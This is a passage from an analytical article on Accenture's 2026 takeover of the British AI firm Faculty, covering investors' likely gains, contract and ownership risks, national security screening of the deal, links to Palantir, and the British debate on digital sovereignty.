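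That assumes somebody kept the shares until 2026. The trustee of Agnew's blind trust could have sold them at any time. Agnew left the government in January 2022 and could then have taken back control of whatever remained. Whether he still had an interest at the time of the sale does not appear to be public. The size of Lord Nash's holding is not known, so his gain is even harder to estimate. On the same assumptions, every £1,000 of shares at the 2019 price would have become worth about £6,500.

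Adding £3m of pandemic contracts to Faculty's value would have earned Agnew only about £3,400. But Apax named the Early Warning System as one of the projects behind Faculty's position in the market, so the work was worth more to shareholders than its fees. If a tenth (another invented figure) of the sale price was due to the reputation Faculty gained in the pandemic, Agnew's share of that would be about £58,000. Nobody could have counted on this in 2020, when Faculty might equally have failed, but it shows why a small stake in a young company can create a more serious conflict of interest than its current value suggests. It is not evidence that Agnew did anything to help Faculty.

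The Guardian's owner, the Scott Trust, probably did better. GMG Ventures, the fund it financed, held about 1.7 per cent of Faculty after investing in 2019. With the same 30 per cent reduction, that stake would have brought in about £8.9m from an investment of less than £1.4m, before the fund managers took their share.

The fund also seems to have kept its stake until the sale. GMG Ventures appears to have been renamed Mercuri, and Apax thanked Mercuri among the early investors without mentioning GMG Ventures. A Mercuri partner made one of the two public statements about Faculty's value. If Mercuri and GMG Ventures are the same fund, the "unicorn" valuation comes partly from an investor backed by the owner of the newspaper that had done most to publicise Faculty's links to Vote Leave.

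## Did the sale reduce British control over government AI?

The sale moved final control of Faculty from its board and shareholders to Accenture, a multinational legally based in Ireland whose main market is the United States. Government departments kept their contracts, and English courts can still enforce them. Britain lost some influence over what Faculty builds next and for whom. But Faculty already relied on American AI models, so some of the exposure to decisions made in Washington predated the sale.

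### Warner's remarks on sovereignty

The Register pointed out that Marc Warner had argued for British technological sovereignty and was now selling his company to a multinational. Technological, or digital, sovereignty is a state's ability to control the technology its public services depend on.

Warner discussed the subject on the Anglofuturism podcast on 30 April 2025, eight months before the sale. The episode description, Anglofuturism's *Marc Warner on AI, State Capacity, and Britain's Technological Future* (2025), lists Britain's missed opportunities in cloud computing and in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind tools such as ChatGPT. It also lists what the country could still do to ensure its sovereignty and procurement rules that favour "foreign tech giants over British companies". The Register was probably quoting this interview. One rewrite of its article dates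 the remarks to April 2026, apparently a mistake for 2025, since The Register quoted them in January 2026.

The charge of inconsistency is only partly fair. Faculty does not run a cloud or train foundation models, so Warner could want Britain to own those and still sell a company that applies other firms' models. His complaint about procurement is also a reason to sell, because if the rules favour large foreign suppliers, a British company gains by joining one. Still, few British AI companies had ten years' experience of working with government, and the sale left one fewer of them independent. Apax would have wanted to sell its stake eventually, as private equity funds do. Public information does not appear to show whether Faculty could have found a British buyer or floated on the London stock market.

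### What changes when a supplier is bought

A company normally remains party to its existing contracts when another company buys its shares, so a department that hired Faculty in 2025 still has the same supplier on the same terms. Those terms set where Faculty must keep data, who owns the models it builds and when the department may end the contract. If the NHS secured the intellectual property from Faculty's pandemic work, as the government said, it keeps those rights whoever owns the company.

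Standard government terms usually require a supplier to tell the department about a change of control, and often let the department end the contract if it objects. Individual contracts vary, and the right to end one is of little use if nobody else can take over the work. A department that can't run a model without Faculty's staff would be reluctant to end the contract.

Accenture can now decide everything the contracts leave open, including which products Faculty develops, where its best scientists work, which public contracts it bids for and what it charges for future work. Forrester's *Service Providers Are Acquiring Their Way To Relevance And Survival* warns customers that when a consultancy buys a product, the product may become available only through that consultancy, or the new owner may stop improving it. Forrester advises customers to ask for a development plan and for the freedom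 to bring in another firm to work with the product.

The first risk seems more serious for users of Frontier, Faculty's software. Accenture was already its preferred installer and now has little reason to help rival consultancies sell it. Neglect is less likely soon, because Accenture bought Faculty partly to earn money from software.

### How foreign is Accenture?

Reporters described Accenture's nationality differently. City AM called it a "Dublin-based US firm", Tech.eu called it a multinational founded in the US, and UKTN's *Accenture and Palantir to support UK AI group’s data centre rollout* (2026) called it American. Its parent company is Irish, so Irish law governs its directors' duties. Its shares trade in New York, so American securities regulators oversee it too. Its main market is the United States, according to Lunden.

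Accenture's American business probably matters most, because a government can put pressure on a company as a customer as well as through the law. Lunden reports that in 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled $5.1bn of work with Accenture and other contractors. Faculty's largest known British contracts are worth up to £6m each. If the US and British governments made conflicting demands of Accenture, it would have far more to lose in the US. There is no sign that the US government has asked it for anything involving Faculty.

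The CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets American authorities with a warrant demand data from communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction, even if the servers are in another country. A House of Lords Library briefing on digital sovereignty covers this concern. Whether the Act applies to Faculty's work would depend on the service and on whether an Accenture company under US jurisdiction controlled the data. If a department keeps the data on its own systems and lets Faculty's staff work on it there, Accenture may have nothing to hand over. The Covid-19 Data Store ran on Microsoft's cloud, so an American company already held that data while Faculty was independent.

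The same is true of the AI models that Faculty uses. Faculty built its business mainly on existing models, according to Lunden, and the best-known ones are American. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to the University of Surrey, Anthropic could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it disabled the models. Any British company that had built a product on them would have lost access, regardless of who owned the company. The sale gave the US government a second way to affect Faculty's work, by putting pressure on its parent company.

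### Did the government screen the deal?

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the government block a purchase or attach conditions to it. In 17 sensitive sectors, buyers must notify the government and wait for approval before they complete a deal. The duty applies when a buyer's holding passes 25, 50 or 75 per cent, as the law firm Gaby Hardwicke explains. Accenture bought the whole company, so it had to notify the government if Faculty's work fell within one of those sectors.

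Building AI is not enough by itself. *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), the regulations that define the sectors, describe AI as technology that enables software or a device to do three things in pursuit of a specific objective:

- perceive its environment through data;
- interpret data by automated processing designed to approximate cognitive abilities;
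- make recommendations, predictions or decisions.

Under the regulations, a company is in the AI sector if it researches AI, or develops products that use it, for at least one of three purposes: "the identification or tracking of objects, people or events", advanced robotics and cyber security.

A forecast of hospital admissions probably falls outside this list, although a lawyer might argue about what counts as identifying an event. Faculty's drone work with Hadean is a much closer match, because Hadean describes it as "subject identification" and "tracking object movement", which is nearly the wording of the first purpose. If Faculty was still developing such software in January 2026, notification was almost certainly mandatory. Faculty's contracts with the Ministry of Defence may also have brought it within the defence sector, which is listed separately.

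If a company doesn't notify the government of a deal when the law requires it to, the deal is void and those involved may have committed a criminal offence, according to Russell-Cooke's *Investing in AI companies*. Companies can also voluntarily notify the government of deals outside the 17 sectors, and the government can examine deals that nobody has notified, according to the law firm Wiggin.

Little is public about any government review of the sale. Apax said that completion depended on "required regulatory approvals" but did not name them, and they may have included approvals from competition authorities. The government publishes orders that block a deal or impose conditions, but it does not announce ordinary clearances. It said in a March 2026 consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act notifiable acquisition specification of qualifying entities regulations*, that it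 clears most deals within 30 working days. Accenture completed the purchase 49 working days after announcing it, which left enough time for a routine review.

Goldman Sachs and two large law firms advised Faculty and its managers, so the companies are unlikely to have forgotten to notify the government. The most plausible account is that they told the government about the deal and it let the sale go ahead, but neither company appears to have said so. Without a published decision, outsiders can't tell whether officials considered the disinformation platform or the safety tests of AI models, or looked only at the defence work.

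The government plans to narrow the definition of the AI sector in its mandatory notification rules for foreign investment. Bristows' *Changes announced to the UK FDI mandatory notification regime* says the new definition will exclude businesses that only use off-the-shelf AI tools. Faculty's business is developing AI, so the change would probably not exempt a similar sale. The screening deals with threats to national security, so a purchase can pass it easily and still leave the state with fewer British suppliers to choose from.

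### Did Britain lose an alternative to Palantir?

Bloomberg's description of Faculty as a British rival to Palantir became more awkward in June 2026, five months after the announcement, when the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called on the government to end the NHS's contract with Palantir. The committee said the company's growing presence in the public sector was an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to AJ Bell's *UK urged to end NHS contract with US AI firm Palantir*. It was worried about relying on a few American companies, and said its objection was neither ideological nor about the quality of Palantir's products.

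LBC's report on the committee's findings quoted a call to support "domestic alternatives through smarter procurement". *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision*, an article in Civil Service World, urged ministers to use a break clause in the NHS contract in 2027 and said Britain had plenty of capable companies that lacked only sustained government support. Had Faculty remained independent, its experience of NHS data would have made it an obvious candidate for some of the work.

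Faculty would not have been a complete replacement. Its strength in the pandemic was forecasting rather than the underlying data platform, and there is no public example of Frontier running a platform for an entire health service. With about 400 staff and many other customers, Faculty would have needed partners for a job that size.

Accenture could supply the extra people, but it also makes money from Palantir. In October 2025 it bought Decho, a British consultancy with more than 40 engineers who specialise in Palantir's software. Accenture planned to add them to its UK data and AI business and expand its Palantir work for health and public service clients, according to Consulting Point's *Accenture acquires Decho to further scale Palantir and gen AI capabilities* (2025).

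Accenture has since set up a Palantir business group. Smith (2026) reported in *Accenture Bets on Palantir Momentum* that Accenture was training more than 2,000 consultants, about five times Faculty's staff. On 21 January 2026, fifteen days after the Faculty announcement, Accenture (2026) described joint work with Palantir for Sovereign AI, a British company that wanted help with its data centres. Accenture also has a stake in the NHS contract that the committee wants to end. When NHS England chose Palantir for its national data platform in 2023, it named Accenture among the companies that would support the work.

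If the NHS looked for a replacement, Accenture would have to decide whether to let Faculty compete against a product that Accenture's own consultants install. It might well allow this, since large consultancies often sell competing products. But a department that asks Accenture whether to choose Foundry or Frontier can't be sure that the advice is unaffected by how much Accenture would earn from each. Faculty had no such conflict when it was independent. This is a stronger argument against the sale than Accenture's nationality, because it would apply just as much if Accenture were British.

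### The case for the sale

Mark Beith of Apax said that Accenture gave Faculty "a global platform to industrialise applied AI". Faculty had grown on little capital, and British technology companies often complain that they can't raise enough money to grow large. In a Commons debate on 10 March 2026, six days before Accenture completed the purchase, the Labour MP Will Stone said that defence technology companies cannot get finance when they reach the point of scaling up (Parallel Parliament (2026)). Neither Faculty nor its investors appear to have said that Faculty had this problem, but if it did, the realistic alternative to the sale may have been a British company too small to take on national projects.

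Warner's new post is a weaker reason to think Britain kept control. As chief technology officer, he can influence which technology a global company develops and perhaps how much of that work it does in London. But he now has to act in Accenture's interests, and Accenture can replace him, so his promotion gives Britain no lasting say over Faculty.

The sale did reward people who had backed a young British company. Lunden cites a valuation of just under $300m from the last funding round in 2020 or 2021, so a price above $1bn would be more than three times that. She confirms that Mercuri is the former GMG Ventures. Mercuri and LocalGlobe invest in start-ups and may put part of their gains into new ones. Some of the money will have left the country, since the early investor Jaan Tallinn is Estonian and private equity funds like Apax's usually invest for clients in many countries.

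Some British suppliers don't think ownership should decide who gets public work. Jenkinson, who runs the British AI company Whitespace, argues in *The unhelpful nationalism of ‘Buy British’ in defence* that British companies should win defence contracts because they are better at the job. Whitespace could gain from a rule favouring domestic suppliers, so his opposition to one carries some weight. He would rather the government bought faster, because long delays can ruin a growing company. But his argument is about how to choose a supplier, and the risk with Faculty arose after departments had chosen it.

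### The 2026 debate on digital sovereignty

The sale came at the start of a year when British politicians repeatedly argued about dependence on American technology. By June, disagreement over the Iran war had strained relations with Washington, and Martin (2026) reported in *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick* that Britain wanted AI sovereignty "of a kind" but faced many obstacles.

The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, made the broadest case for change. Its April 2026 report, *Tech Giants and Giant slayers*, includes a section on the effects of selling British technology companies to tech giants. The group argues that a few large companies have captured the market for Britain's critical infrastructure and then lobbied for policies that deepen Britain's dependence on them. It also warns that the US can use sanctions to stop a company from supplying a government, an institution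 or an individual (Open Rights Group's *New report*).

Only part of this argument fits Faculty. Accenture is a huge consultancy, but it doesn't control a market the way the largest cloud companies do. The warning about sanctions is more relevant, because Accenture has too much business in the US to ignore an American order. A complete ban on serving the British government would be an extreme step against an ally, and is much less likely than a restriction on a particular model or customer.

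Ministers have used a looser idea of sovereignty. The House of Lords Library found that the UK had no explicit strategy for digital sovereignty but had tried to develop its own capabilities in areas such as AI. In the March debate, an MP quoted a definition of sovereign capability as "ensuring the UK has what it needs to become a global leader in AI". This definition doesn't mention who owns the companies, so under it the sale need not count as a loss of sovereign capability. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy*, published in July 2026 after Keir Starmer had resigned as prime minister, recommended building up both national strengths and alliances to give a medium-sized country more leverage.

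Accenture sells services meant to give countries control over their own technology. Its chief executive, Julie Sweet, said at Davos in January that it was helping countries with sovereign AI, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture CEO Says Countries Need Data Centres for Sovereign AI* (2026). On 1 December it announced a partnership with ChapsVision to offer "sovereign" data and AI in Europe, as ABC Bourse's *Accenture et ChapsVision s’allient pour des solutions souveraines de données et d’IA* (2026) reported. A day later Accenture Federal Services announced a partnership with Reflection to offer the same to the US government. A multinational can help a country control its technology, but the country has to secure that control in the contract, because the supplier will also be working for other governments.

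Buying British would not have prevented any of this, since Faculty was British when departments hired it. The digital minister, Ian Murray, has said that his department's spending controls examine individual contracts for sovereignty, but that kind of check happens at the time of purchase, and the supplier may be sold a year later. One answer is a "digital commons", meaning technology that anyone may use and adapt, which the Open Rights Group is interested in. If a department holds the code and the right to run it, a new owner can't take the system away, although the department still needs people who understand it. The University of Surrey recommends that governments address the risk of losing access to advanced AI in their procurement terms, and negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts.
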